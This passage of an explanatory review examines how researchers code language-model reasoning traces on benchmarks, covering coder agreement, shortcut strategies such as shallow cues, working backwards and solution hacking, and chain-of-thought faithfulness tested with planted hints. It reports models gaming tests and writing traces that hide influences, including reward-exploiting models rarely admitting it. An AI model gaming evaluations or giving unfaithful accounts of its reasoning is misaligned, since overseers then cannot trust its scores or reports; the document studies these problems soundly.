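Balepur and colleagues sampled 180 choices-only traces on ARC, with both right and wrong answers, taking 60 each from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B Instruct. One author derived the themes in two rounds of coding, which produced five strategies and a code for traces that do not support the answer given. The team chose these three models because they did well without the question, so the codes may fit the other nine models in the study less well. The team later repeated the procedure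 on MMLU, and on traces from models that could see the whole question.

### What 93 percent agreement means

A second author then independently labelled 20 randomly chosen traces and reached 93 percent agreement with the first. The paper doesn't state how agreement was counted, but it can't be the share of traces that matched, because 18 out of 20 would be 90 percent and 19 would be 95. The researchers most likely counted yes-or-no decisions about whether a trace contains a given code, which is also how they recorded the codes for their statistical analysis. Six codes and 20 traces make 120 decisions, and 112 matches would be 93 percent. With only the five strategies, there would be 100 decisions and 93 matches.

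The choice of unit makes a considerable difference. If the two coders disagreed on 8 of 120 decisions and each disagreement fell in a different trace, they labelled only 12 of the 20 traces identically. If all 8 fell in two traces, they labelled 18 identically.

The check also has a narrower purpose than the double reading of the trainees' transcripts. Because the second coder receives a finished codebook, the check shows whether someone else can apply it, not whether a fresh reader would have arrived at the same five strategies.

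A further problem is that coders sometimes agree by luck, especially on rare codes, where both will usually answer "no". *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected from chance, then

> κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>).

Kappa is 1 when the coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance predicts. Suppose that both coders find a code in a share *p* of the traces. If they assigned it at random at that rate, they would both say "yes" with probability *p*² and both say "no" with probability (1 − *p*)², so *p*<sub>e</sub> is the sum of the two. With 93 percent observed agreement:

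- for a code in half of the traces, *p*<sub>e</sub> = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, and κ = 0.43/0.50 = 0.86;
- for a code in a tenth of the traces, *p*<sub>e</sub> = 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82, and κ = 0.11/0.18 ≈ 0.61.

In the rarer case, if there are 200 traces and each coder marks 20, disagreeing on 14 means that both marked the same 13 and each marked 7 that the other did not. They therefore agreed on fewer than half of the 27 traces in which at least one of them saw the strategy. Most of the 93 percent agreement comes from the 173 traces that neither marked.

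In *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score 60 interviews with mathematics teachers on four themes, and compared its scores with those that two experts had agreed on. For one theme, how two quantities change together, the model matched the experts 93 percent of the time, but kappa was only 0.20. When the researchers ran the model ten times on each interview and took the majority score, agreement rose to 97 percent and kappa to 0.49, although the model matched the experts on only about two more interviews. Kappa can reveal weak agreement when most cases fall in one category, but it also varies widely when few cases fall in the other.

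Balepur and colleagues give neither a kappa nor separate agreement figures for each code. A strategy that occurs in a tenth of traces would appear in only about two of the 20 that the second author labelled. The 93 percent agreement is therefore decent evidence that the common codes can be applied consistently, but little evidence about the rare ones. If shallow cues are among the rare codes, the label that matters most to the debate about benchmarks would have the least support. Having the second author label all 180 traces would have settled this with modest extra work.

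### Language models as coders

In the Game of 24 study, two of the researchers each coded 50 transcripts by hand, taking 8 hours and 15 minutes on average. At that pace, coding all 4,947 transcripts would have taken 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded them all in under two hours for $74.

Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how well models do this coding. Models and human coders turned each transcript into a diagram of the player's search, with a point for each set of numbers still available and a line for each operation the player considered. The researchers compared diagrams by counting the changes needed to turn one into another, adjusted for size. All seven models they tested agreed with the human coders significantly less than the two humans agreed with each other. The best models came fairly close, and their diagrams usually captured the main path to the solution. All seven date from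 2025 or earlier, so the gap may have narrowed since. But it is much easier to identify arithmetic steps than to tell a shallow cue from an informed one, and models may do worse at codes that need more interpretation.

How well a model codes also depends on how carefully people explain the codebook to it. Tang and colleagues began with a simple prompt, which gave kappas between 0.36 and 0.43 against the experts' scores. They then revised the definitions and examples, using 12 interviews that they kept out of the final test, and kappa rose to between 0.49 and 0.61. Asking the model to reason through the evidence step by step improved results with the revised prompt but worsened them with the original. In the best condition, GPT-4.1 matched the experts on all four themes in only 47 percent of interviews.

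Large-scale studies of model traces usually start from a fixed coding scheme instead of deriving codes from the data. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o label 15,282 traces from 15 models for behaviours such as planning, self-correction and expressing doubt, and for errors such as skipping necessary steps. To check the labels, they had three other language models label 600 traces on mathematics problems. Average agreement across all behaviours was 83.7 to 88.8 percent, depending on the pair of judges, but kappa was only 0.46 to 0.56. People also checked 120 traces and agreed with GPT-4o on 95.1 percent of 720 yes-or-no decisions, with a kappa of 0.902.

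Nyandwi and colleagues state the unit and give a kappa, so readers can interpret the 95.1 percent, unlike the 93 percent. However, the human check covered only six central behaviours, and judges agreed less on vaguer ones such as self-awareness. It is also unclear whether the human checkers could see GPT-4o's labels. If so, seeing them may have made agreement more likely.

A more serious concern is that GPT-4o saw the correct answer while it labelled. For each behaviour, Nyandwi and colleagues compared the models' accuracy when it was present with their accuracy when it was absent. One behaviour was *confidence calibration*, meaning that a model sounds as certain as its reasoning warrants. Text-only models were right 99.6 percent of the time when GPT-4o marked it as present and 20.0 percent when it did not. Part of this gap may come from the labelling, because a judge that knows an answer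 is wrong can easily decide that the model was overconfident. The researchers point out that GPT-4o rarely marked calibration as present in lucky guesses, where the answer was right but the reasoning was poor. That is evidence that it was not just copying correctness, though GPT-4o also decided which answers were lucky guesses. Human coders may be biased in the same way if they know that a remark led to a wrong answer, since they may be quicker to call it shallow. Hiding the answer key from coders would prevent this.

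Another limitation of fixed schemes is the time needed to apply them by hand, which is clearest in the largest study. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) looked for 28 elements of reasoning, drawn from cognitive science research, in 192,000 traces from 18 models. An earlier version covered 171,485 traces from 17 models and applied its labels to particular portions of a trace, according to The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think*. Labeling 192,000 traces by hand would take about 32,000 hours at roughly ten minutes each, the pace of the coders in the Game of 24 study.

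Li and colleagues applied the same scheme to 1,346 human think-aloud transcripts. People's accounts became incoherent when they went wrong, but the models' incorrect traces stayed highly coherent. A coder therefore can't treat coherent reasoning as a sign that a model has solved the problem.

But the 28 elements were not designed for exams, and none of them is elimination, guessing the question or picking the odd one out. In the invented trace, a coder using this scheme might label the remark about walking pace as verification and the remark about 375 as pattern recognition. Both labels would be defensible, but they would also fit a trace in which the model actually calculated the speed. So the scheme can show how often models check their work, but not how often they exploit the format of a test. Developing codes from the traces themselves is much better for finding strategies that nobody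 listed in advance, and those codes can then become the fixed scheme for a larger study.

### Keyword searches

The easiest way to identify strategies in traces is to search for phrases such as "eliminate", "odd one out" or "the question is probably". Because a program applies the same rule to every trace, anyone can reproduce the count exactly, unlike counts that rely on human judgement or on a language model whose labels vary between runs.

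A keyword search can miss strategies that a model uses without naming them. The invented trace rejects three options but never uses "eliminate" or "rule out", so a search for those terms would miss it. The same search could wrongly count a trace in which a model solving a pair of equations writes that it will eliminate *x*. Models also differ in vocabulary, so one may score higher on a keyword count just because it names its strategies more often.

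Mentioning a strategy is also different from using it. In *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction*, Zhang, Jin and Xue (2026) wanted to identify the skills needed for each question in a set on subtracting fractions, so they asked models to label every step of their solutions with the skill it used. Their rules allowed a label only if the step performed the operation. A step that mentioned simplifying a fraction, or noted that the result was already in simplest form, did not count as simplifying.

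Even with those rules, the skills recovered from the traces overlapped less with an expert list (0.809 on average) than the skills the models named when asked directly (0.877). Zhang and colleagues attributed the disagreements partly to the labelling rules and to how models divided their work into steps. The expert list is itself a judgement, so some of these mismatches may not be errors. A keyword search can't make such distinctions, so it is probably best used to find candidate passages for someone to read.

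### Full traces and summaries

All these methods depend on the text the coder receives. Some developers show users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. Balepur and colleagues used the developer's built-in reasoning setting for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, but do not say whether they coded summaries or full text. Qwen3 Instruct had no such setting, so they asked it to write out its reasoning in its ordinary answer, which they could read in full.

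Some of the printed traces have headings such as "Initial Assessment and Strategy Development". These traces look more like an edited account than working notes, although a model can produce headings unprompted. The prompts printed for the reasoning models also ask for step-by-step reasoning in the final response, so the coded text could be an explanation the model wrote after finishing its built-in reasoning.

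A summary of the invented trace might read: "The model compared the options with typical vehicle speeds and chose 60 km/h." This is accurate, but it omits the guess about the question and the remark about 375, so a coder would record only elimination and miss the shallow cue. If a summary also rearranged the steps, the coder could no longer tell whether a shortcut remark selected the answer or only checked it. A summary may also lead a coder to record too many strategies, for example by describing a passing comment as one. If some models' traces are summaries and others are complete, differences between the models may come from the summarising.

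Summaries of reasoning traces have a rough equivalent in human research. The 14 participants in *Exploring examinee behaviours as validity evidence*, who ranged from medical students to staff physicians, answered questions in sets of five and described their thinking only after each set. Such accounts rely on memory and are probably tidier than the thinking was. Test-taking behaviours still appeared in them, alongside clinical reasoning and reactions to the questions. Similarly, a strategy that appears in a summary of a model's reasoning was probably in the original trace, but its absence is weak evidence that the model never wrote it.

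Researchers can avoid this problem by running open-weight models themselves, as Nyandwi and colleagues did, keeping every trace in full. Even a complete trace may not show what produced the answer, though. Their models also had between 3 and 9 billion parameters and are far weaker than the commercial models whose benchmark scores attract the most attention.

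## Which strategies the traces contain

The table lists the six codes that Balepur and colleagues used for choices-only traces, with an example of each and the knowledge behind it.

| Code | What the model does | Example | Knowledge it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | Recognises an option as true | Calls "need energy to survive" a universal truth | Basic biology |
| Discarding inaccurate options | Rejects options that contain an error | Rejects an option in which spiders eat grass | What animals eat |
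| Naming patterns | Describes how the options resemble each other or differ | Notes that three options are non-renewable resources | Which resources are renewable |
| Inferring the question | Guesses the missing stem and answers it | Decides that the question asks how to get reliable results | How experiments work |
| Shallow cue | Relies on a surface feature | Picks 1.5 as the "messiest" number | None |
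| Unsupported answer | Picks an option that its reasoning does not favour | Writes that no definitive prediction is possible, then picks D | Not applicable |

Balepur and colleagues report that shallow cues appeared in some traces, but strategies that use knowledge were more common, and unsupported answers were rare.

A strategy may use some knowledge but not enough to find the right answer. The option "All living things need energy to survive" is true, but it would be wrong if the question asked how plants differ from animals.

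### Several strategies in one trace

The longer traces combine strategies. In one, the options were oil, coal, trees and aluminium. The model identified trees as the only renewable resource and aluminium as the only metal, so there were two candidates for the odd one out. It then considered which difference an examiner was more likely to ask about, guessed that the question was "Which of the following is a renewable resource?", and chose trees. This took knowledge of the materials and a sense of what schools teach.

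In another trace, the options were a bar graph, a line graph, a scatterplot and a stem-and-leaf plot. The model correctly described what each is for and suggested that the question might ask which one best shows how data are distributed. But it chose the stem-and-leaf plot because it is less common than the others. A coder could record recalled facts, an inferred question and a shallow cue in this trace. The model's stated reason was the shallow cue, which Balepur and colleagues took as a sign that the item was flawed.

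A third trace, with the options −1, +1, −2 and +2, falls between patterns and shallow cues. The model noted that the numbers were symmetric around zero, listed some uses of +1 in mathematics, and chose +1 because it thought +1 was often the correct answer in such lists. The researchers present this as an example of finding patterns in the choices, but the final step is a guess about examiners' habits. Coders who file such traces under patterns alone will undercount shallow cues.

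### What separates success from failure

Balepur and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of a correct answer differ when a strategy is present, holding the other strategies and the choice of model fixed. The table shows their coefficients converted to odds ratios, with p-values in brackets. A ratio below 1 means that a correct answer was less likely when the strategy was present.

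| Code | ARC | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 1.03 (0.888) | 1.43 (0.071) |
| Discarding inaccurate options | 1.29 (0.197) | 1.09 (0.700) |
| Naming patterns | 0.71 (0.090) | 0.70 (0.065) |
| Inferring the question | 0.98 (0.906) | 1.12 (0.511) |
| Shallow cue | 0.50 (0.002) | 0.86 (0.528) |
| Unsupported answer | 0.23 (0.067) | No usable estimate |

On ARC, the odds of success were about half as high when a trace contained a shallow cue. The link between unsupported answers and failure had a p-value of 0.067, just short of significance at the 5 percent level, although the researchers write that it was significant at that level. On MMLU, no strategy predicted success or failure. The MMLU estimate for unsupported answers has a standard error of more than 43,000, which usually means every trace with that code had the same outcome, in this case failure.

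Balepur and colleagues interpret the MMLU result as showing that models consistently use unproblematic strategies, whether or not they reach the correct answer. The regression can't show that, because it measures how strategies relate to success, not how common they are. The 95 percent confidence interval for shallow cues on MMLU is also wide, from 0.54 to 1.37, so a substantial drop in the odds of success remains possible.

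The standard errors reported for the five strategies on ARC, between 0.175 and 0.231, are also too small for a regression on 180 traces. In an ordinary logistic regression on *n* traces, the standard error for a yes-or-no predictor is at least 4/√*n*, which is 0.30 for 180 traces. The regression therefore seems to have used more than 180 rows of data, perhaps because some traces appear more than once. Until someone checks this against the released data, the p-values are only a rough guide.

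Correct and incorrect answers differed most clearly in whether the model had inferred the right question. On ARC, when models inferred a question, it had the same meaning as the original in 83 percent of the cases they answered correctly and 9 percent of the cases they answered incorrectly. On MMLU, the figures were 77 and 13 percent. Inferring a question did not predict success in the regression because that code covers both good and bad guesses.

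These percentages are the shares of successes and failures in which the inferred question matched the real one. To see how accuracy differs between matches and mismatches, suppose that 100 of the ARC traces with an inferred question were successes and 100 were failures. The model would have guessed the right question in 92 of them and answered 83 of those correctly, or 90 percent. In the other 108 it would have answered only 17 correctly, or 16 percent, which is below chance, as one might expect if a wrong question leads the model to a distractor.

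None of this proves that the strategies caused the outcomes. A model may turn to a shallow cue only when it has nothing better, as test-wise students do in Rogers and Bateson's account. The cue would then be a sign of a difficult item, which the model might have failed even without the cue. A model could also settle on an option first and then write a question to fit it. If that option was correct, the question would probably resemble the original, even though it played no part in the choice.

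Memorisation is also possible, since Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out leakage of the items into training data. No inferred question matched the original word for word, but a model could have memorised the gist of a question without being able to reproduce its wording.

### Traces with the full question

Benchmarks normally include the question, so the most relevant traces come from models that were given it. Balepur and colleagues coded such traces for the same ARC and MMLU items they used in their choices-only analysis.

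The models still recalled facts, discarded inaccurate options and named patterns. They never guessed the question, because they were given it. They also used shallow cues, but mostly to check a finished solution, as in the remark about turtle speeds. In other traces, a model called the answer it had reached a "textbook example", a judgment that relies on what exams usually contain.

This is the study's best evidence against the idea that choices-only shortcuts explain ordinary benchmark scores, but the researchers don't report how many shallow cues came before the solution, or how often a second coder agreed with the first on these traces. The traces also come from only three models, which may have written them after reaching an answer and changed the order of the remarks.

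Strong models can solve most ARC and MMLU questions directly, so they have little need for shortcuts. They may need shortcuts more on SuperGPQA's graduate-level questions, where some models scored almost as well without the question stem as with it, but the researchers did not code traces from that benchmark.

### Working backwards from the options

Some strategies need both the stem and the options, so no choices-only test can reveal them. Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2025), in *STEER-ME*, describe one from a benchmark of microeconomics questions. In one question, a wallet maker called John has 3.3 units of capital and wants to know how much more to invest. If he adds *x* units, his expected profit, leaving out costs he has already paid, is

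> 0.37 × 2.74 × 3.97 × (3.3 + *x*)<sup>0.45</sup> − *x*².

Here 0.37 is the weight he gives to future revenue, 2.74 is the expected price of a wallet, and 3.97 × (3.3 + *x*)<sup>0.45</sup> is the number of wallets he can make. The last term is the cost of adding capital. The options for *x* are 0.44, 0.14, 1.1 and 0.09.

The intended method is to differentiate the profit with respect to *x* and set the result to zero. This gives *x* = 0.907 × (3.3 + *x*)<sup>−0.55</sup>, which one can solve numerically to get about 0.44. With the options available, there is an easier way, which is to calculate the profit for each and pick the largest:

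| Option | Profit |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | 6.97 |
| 0.14 | 7.01 |
| 0.44 | 7.10 |
| 1.1 | 6.64 |

On a profit-maximisation question, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, worked out the profit function and then compared the answer options instead of solving for the maximum. Raman and colleagues found the same shortcut in every correct response they spot-checked from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on profit maximisation, though they don't say how many they checked. They call it a "cheating" strategy but note that human test-takers commonly use it too.

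Unlike choosing the messiest number, working backwards requires the model to understand the economics well enough to write down the right function. If it then does the arithmetic correctly, it is certain to find the best option. But it skips the optimisation, which is the skill the question was meant to test. A manager could sensibly use the same method to compare four proposed budgets, but not to come up with a budget.

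The shortcut also didn't make GPT-4o good at these questions. It answered 33.2 percent correctly when it saw the options before reasoning and 27.1 percent when it saw them only afterwards. Both models are old, and a stronger one might solve the equation directly or make fewer errors with the shortcut.

*Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, from some of the same researchers, cites the economics study for another behaviour, "contextual anchoring" on the options. Anchoring generally means that a number someone has seen pulls their own estimate towards it. This would be harder to code than working backwards, because the options can affect a calculation without the model mentioning them.

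A simpler way to use the options is to calculate an answer and choose the closest option. If a model made a small error on the train question and got 58 km/h, it could correct its answer to 60 by choosing the nearest option. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* looked for this in cases where a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them. Models picked the nearest option in only about 23 percent of these cases, so most of the benefit must have come in other ways.

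### "None of the above" as a trick question

The same study tested what models do when one option is the statement that no other option is correct. The researchers withheld the question and replaced the correct answer with this statement in a quarter of the four-option items and a wrong answer in the rest, so a model that always chose it would score 25 percent. Reasoning models chose it 55.82 percent of the time on average, and other models 30.05 percent.

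When the researchers read the traces, reasoning models seemed more often to treat the item as a trick question, to which "none of the above" is a common answer. This explicit strategy relies on guessing what the examiner intended, and here it led the models to wrong answers. The researchers describe this pattern as an impression and do not report a count. The high rate may also have an explanation that doesn't involve a test-taking strategy, because a model that can't tell what the question is may choose "no other option is correct" as the closest thing to declining to answer.

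Models don't seem to favour this option when they can see the question. DeepSeek R1 70B, a reasoning model, chose it 58 percent of the time when it was correct and only about 6 percent of the time when it was not. If anything, the model chose it too rarely. Most of the other reasoning models followed the same pattern, so suspecting a trick probably has little effect on ordinary benchmark scores.

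### Guessing in exams without options

An exam that asks for a short answer, such as a number or a formula, gives a model no options to eliminate or try out. But if a program checks only the final answer, a correct guess still earns the mark. The expected form of the answer can make guessing easier, since far fewer answers are possible if it must be a whole number.

In *Beyond benchmark scores*, Ho, Denain and Glazer (2025) looked for such guesses on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. They work with Epoch AI, the research institute that created the benchmark. Fourteen mathematicians read 29 traces from o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model set to high effort. OpenAI supplied the traces unsummarised, so the mathematicians were not classifying an edited account of the reasoning.

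Thirteen of the 29 traces ended in a correct answer. The mathematicians rated how fully each of these solved the problem as intended. More than half received the top rating, but a substantial minority involved what Ho and colleagues call "cheesing", or guessing the answer without all of the intended reasoning. In one case, the model formed a correct conjecture from informal reasoning and used it to get the answer without trying to prove it.

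This happened even though the problems were designed to resist guessing. The model still needed mathematical skill to find the conjecture, but it omitted the proof, which the final answer did not require. Thirteen correct traces are too few to estimate a rate, and they come from OpenAI's own run on part of the benchmark.

A much larger study covers models from 2026. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, examined 3,528 solutions by 11 models to problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They looked for *solution hacking*, in which a model reaches the correct answer by a shortcut that replaces the reasoning the problem was meant to test. They do not count eliminating answer choices as hacking, so their codes complement those for multiple-choice exams:

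- **Numerical search:** trying values until one fits, when the problem calls for a derivation.
- **Enumeration:** going through candidates and stopping at the first that fits, without ruling out the rest.
- **Pattern guessing:** extending a rule from a few cases without proving it.
- **Formula guessing:** assuming the form of a formula and fitting it to the problem.
- **Answer guessing:** proposing a plausible answer and checking only that it is consistent with the problem.
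- **Other shortcuts:** for example, solving a simpler problem than the one set.

In one example of answer guessing, a model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81 percent metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate and confirmed that the percentage fitted, but never calculated the percentages for the carbonate (87) or the nitrate (77). In an example of pattern guessing, a model worked out a few terms of a sequence (1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 and, later, 16) and guessed a formula involving the golden ratio because it matched those terms. Some models guessed openly. One wrote, "I will bet on a small solution I missed", before proposing an answer.

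As with elimination, it can be debatable whether a shortcut is illegitimate. One problem gave a 32-digit number and asked for the six consecutive primes that multiply to it. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and searched nearby. Ren and colleagues count this as hacking because the search replaced the expected number theory. But every whole number above 1 has only one prime factorisation, so the model proved its answer by finding six primes with the right product.

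To measure how common hacking was, they had specialists with PhDs label 300 solutions, one specialist per solution. They used the labels to calibrate a panel of three language models, which judged the rest. Unlike GPT-4o in the study by Nyandwi and colleagues, the judges did not see the correct answer. The panel flagged 2.2 percent of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3 percent at olympiad level and 37.4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. When the researchers counted only the strongest model in each family, the last two figures fell to 16.1 and 26.3 percent.

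The table shows the results for some of the models on the harder problems.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | All solutions flagged (%) | Correct answers flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 22.0 | 21.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9 | 12.3 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 14.1 | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 21.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0 | 38.2 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 60.4 | 44.1 |

Weaker models generally took more shortcuts, but stronger ones gained more from each. These figures imply that about 43 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's flagged solutions were correct, much the same as for its other solutions, but only about 7 percent of GPT-4.1's flagged solutions were. Guessing well evidently depends on knowledge in short-answer exams too. Newer versions usually took fewer shortcuts, but Claude Opus 4.8 took more than its predecessor.

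The panel agreed with the specialists on 75.4 percent of solutions. It missed 39 percent of the hacks they had found and flagged 17 percent of the solutions they considered sound. Ren and colleagues conclude that all their rates are lower bounds, but this doesn't follow for every model, because when hacking is rare, even a modest rate of false alarms can outnumber the missed hacks. Their conclusion is better supported by a separate correction they made for the errors of an earlier, single-model judge, which raised the estimates for the three strongest of the original models in all three subjects.

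The labels for types of shortcut are even less reliable. On the 67 solutions that both the earlier judge and a specialist had flagged, they chose the same type only 47.8 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.213. The finding that formula guessing dominated in physics and answer guessing in chemistry is therefore tentative.

The form of the answer may matter as much as the difficulty of the problem. The panel flagged 16 percent of solutions on PHYBench, a difficult physics benchmark that asks for formulas, and 42 percent on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Whole numbers and names are easier to guess and check than formulas, which could explain the gap, but the benchmarks also cover different subjects.

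Ren and colleagues also tested instructions not to guess. In the strictest version, three models had to set out a planned derivation before solving the problem, mark which key steps they had guessed, and decline if they couldn't solve it rigorously. The share of flagged solutions fell from 22.3 to 6.9 percent and accuracy fell from 41.5 to 33.3 percent, while the models declined 22.5 percent of the problems. The share of answers that were both correct and unflagged fell from 34.7 to 31.3 percent. It should have risen if the models could derive the answers they had guessed.

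In physics, however, where few guesses had earned marks without the instructions, the instructions lowered the share of correct, unflagged answers from 26.7 to 20.9 percent, so the models were probably declining problems they could solve. The instructions also described what the judges would look for, so some of the drop in flagged solutions may come from guesses that the models wrote up as derivations.

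## Whether a trace shows how the answer was reached

In the invented trace for the train question, the model rejected 375 km/h because it was the only speed that wasn't a six followed by zeros. A researcher could make three different claims about that remark:

- **Mention:** the trace contains the strategy. Coders count mentions, and any reader can check them.
- **Consistency:** the reasoning in the trace supports the answer. It does here, because rejecting three speeds leaves 60 km/h.
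- **Cause:** the model chose 60 km/h because of the strategy and would have been less likely to choose it otherwise. Nobody can check this by reading the trace.

Only the causal claim has implications for the score. If the model answered correctly because 375 looked odd, it might have answered wrongly had the distractor looked normal. If it had already reached 60 and then wrote a justification, changing the distractor would make no difference.

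*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a trace reports what produced the answer. Many researchers assume that traces are faithful. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that built chain of thought into a model or dataset also treated it as a way to interpret the model.

### Three checks on choices-only traces

Before relying on their traces, Balepur and colleagues tested them, first by comparing each model's answers with and without written reasoning. Most models gave the same answer both ways far more often than chance would predict. If the answers had matched no more often than chance, the traces could not have explained how the models answer without reasoning.

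But two methods can give the same answers without having anything else in common. Suppose that both get the same easy half of the items right and, on the rest, each picks at random among three distractors. They will agree on 67 percent of items, compared with 25 percent if both chose at random among four options on every item.

We would also expect a stable answer if the model had decided before it wrote anything. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, compared models' answers before and after reasoning on five multiple-choice datasets. Reasoning models changed their answer in 24 percent of cases, about as often as ordinary chat models. Distilled models, which learn by imitating the output of a stronger reasoning model, changed theirs in 65 percent.

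The researchers also measured how probable the final answer was after each step of the trace. For the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, this probability often stayed flat, which suggests that the model was using the trace to justify a choice it had already made. For QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, it changed noticeably even when the answer stayed the same. So when the answer does not change, the trace may have had no effect, or the model may have used it to reconsider and confirm its choice.

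In the next check, GPT-5 read traces from three models and predicted which option each model had picked. It was right more than 90 percent of the time, which is good evidence that the traces are consistent with the answers. However, a trace that ends with "That leaves 60" makes the answer trivial to predict, however the model reached it. A tidy justification written afterwards would pass this check more easily than a faithful but muddled record of the reasoning. GPT-5 could not tell from the traces which answers were correct.

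For the last check, Balepur and colleagues altered the options in 42 ARC questions that the models had answered correctly from the options alone. For each question, they duplicated the correct option, added a synonym of it, replaced the selected option with nonsense, or made the correct option false. A trace failed if the model kept its answer and the trace didn't mention the alteration. None of the traces failed. In one case the nonsense option was "banana", which the trace described as a possible trick before the model chose another option. In another, two options listed the same parts of a cell, and the trace gave better grammar as the reason for preferring one of them.

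This is the most informative of the three checks, because the researchers changed something and observed the effect. But the alterations were conspicuous, and a model is almost certain to switch its answer when the option it had selected becomes "banana". The check was also easy to pass, since a model could switch because of an alteration and never mention it, which other researchers treat as unfaithful. And if each question counts as one trial, zero failures in 42 is compatible with a true failure rate of about 7 percent. Balepur and colleagues call the traces only "soft evidence".

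### Planting a hint and looking for an admission

In a more demanding test, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, they assume that the hint influenced it and look for an acknowledgement in the trace.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing features to prompts for difficult reasoning tasks, such as a statement attributing an answer to an authority. These features changed models' answers, but the models never mentioned them in their reasoning. As the online essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, this rules out the simplest account, in which the question determines the trace and the trace alone determines the answer.

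In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint on questions from MMLU and GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25 percent of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The traces that omitted the hint were longer than the others, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Models that learned to exploit hints for reward during further training mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

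Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions from the same two benchmarks. Five kinds of hint added text to the prompt, and together they changed 10,276 answers to the one the hint suggested. The table shows how often the traces acknowledged each kind, as judged by two methods.

| What the hint claims | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge (%) | Keywords, then a panel of models (%) |
|---|---|---|
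| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone obtained this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The gap for the professor hint probably arises because the keyword search counted any trace with a phrase such as "the professor said", while Sonnet classified each trace by whether the answer depended on the hint. Many traces apparently mentioned the professor without giving the professor's opinion as the reason for the answer.

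By Sonnet's count, the models acknowledged 69.7 percent of the influential hints overall, with individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. The overall figure by the other method was 82.6 percent. Young says the models' relative rankings are stable across the two methods, but Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh by one and first by the other.

DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate here was 74.8 percent, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young suggests this is because the hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient and the model may have been updated. A disclosure rate from one experiment therefore can't be assumed to hold in another.

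How often models are found to mention a hint also depends on which text researchers check. In a rougher count based on keywords alone, models mentioned the hint in about 87.5 percent of reasoning traces but only 28.6 percent of final answers. Young describes this as suppression, though a final answer is usually short and omits most of the reasoning. If Balepur and colleagues coded explanations written after the built-in reasoning, the lower figure may be the better guide to what those explanations left out.

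There are two reasons to be cautious about applying any of these rates to exam strategies. First, a switch to the hinted option doesn't prove that the hint influenced the model. An unsure model may pick that option by chance on the second attempt, and then it has no influence to acknowledge. Second, a planted sentence about a professor is quite unlike an odd-looking option. The hint in Young's study that came closest to such an option moved the suggested answer to position A without adding any text. It changed only 186 answers, and Young left it out of the comparison.

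Models may be even less likely to mention cues that help them. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. An odd-looking option that happens to be correct is more like a helpful hint. This is one result for one model, but it suggests that successful shortcuts could be the hardest to find in a trace.

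### Whether silence means that a trace is unfaithful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to treating every omission as unfaithful. A trace compresses a complicated computation into a few paragraphs, so it may omit one influence and still describe others accurately. They distinguish an incomplete trace from one that misrepresents the reasoning.

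Researchers planted hints in questions for three small models, and at least 80 percent of the traces influenced by the hints appeared not to mention them. In many settings, replacing such a trace with three dots changed the answer in more than 20 percent of cases, with rates of up to 60 percent. In those cases, the trace evidently affected the answer even though it omitted the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to each question. With 16 attempts, Gemma 3 4B had almost a 90 percent chance of mentioning a professor's suggestion at least once. More attempts did little to increase mentions of hints in the question's metadata or in a pattern of black squares marking the answers. They conclude that the professor's suggestion often influenced responses that didn't mention it.

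That result depends on a weak judge. The language model that looked for mentions agreed with the researchers' labels 80 percent of the time, but only 36 percent of the mentions it reported were real. The chance of at least one such error grows with repeated attempts. If the judge wrongly found a mention in a tenth of traces, it would do so at least once in 81 percent of sets of 16. The evidence from the experiment with three dots is stronger, because the researchers repeated it using only traces that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

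### Shortcuts presented as rigorous solutions

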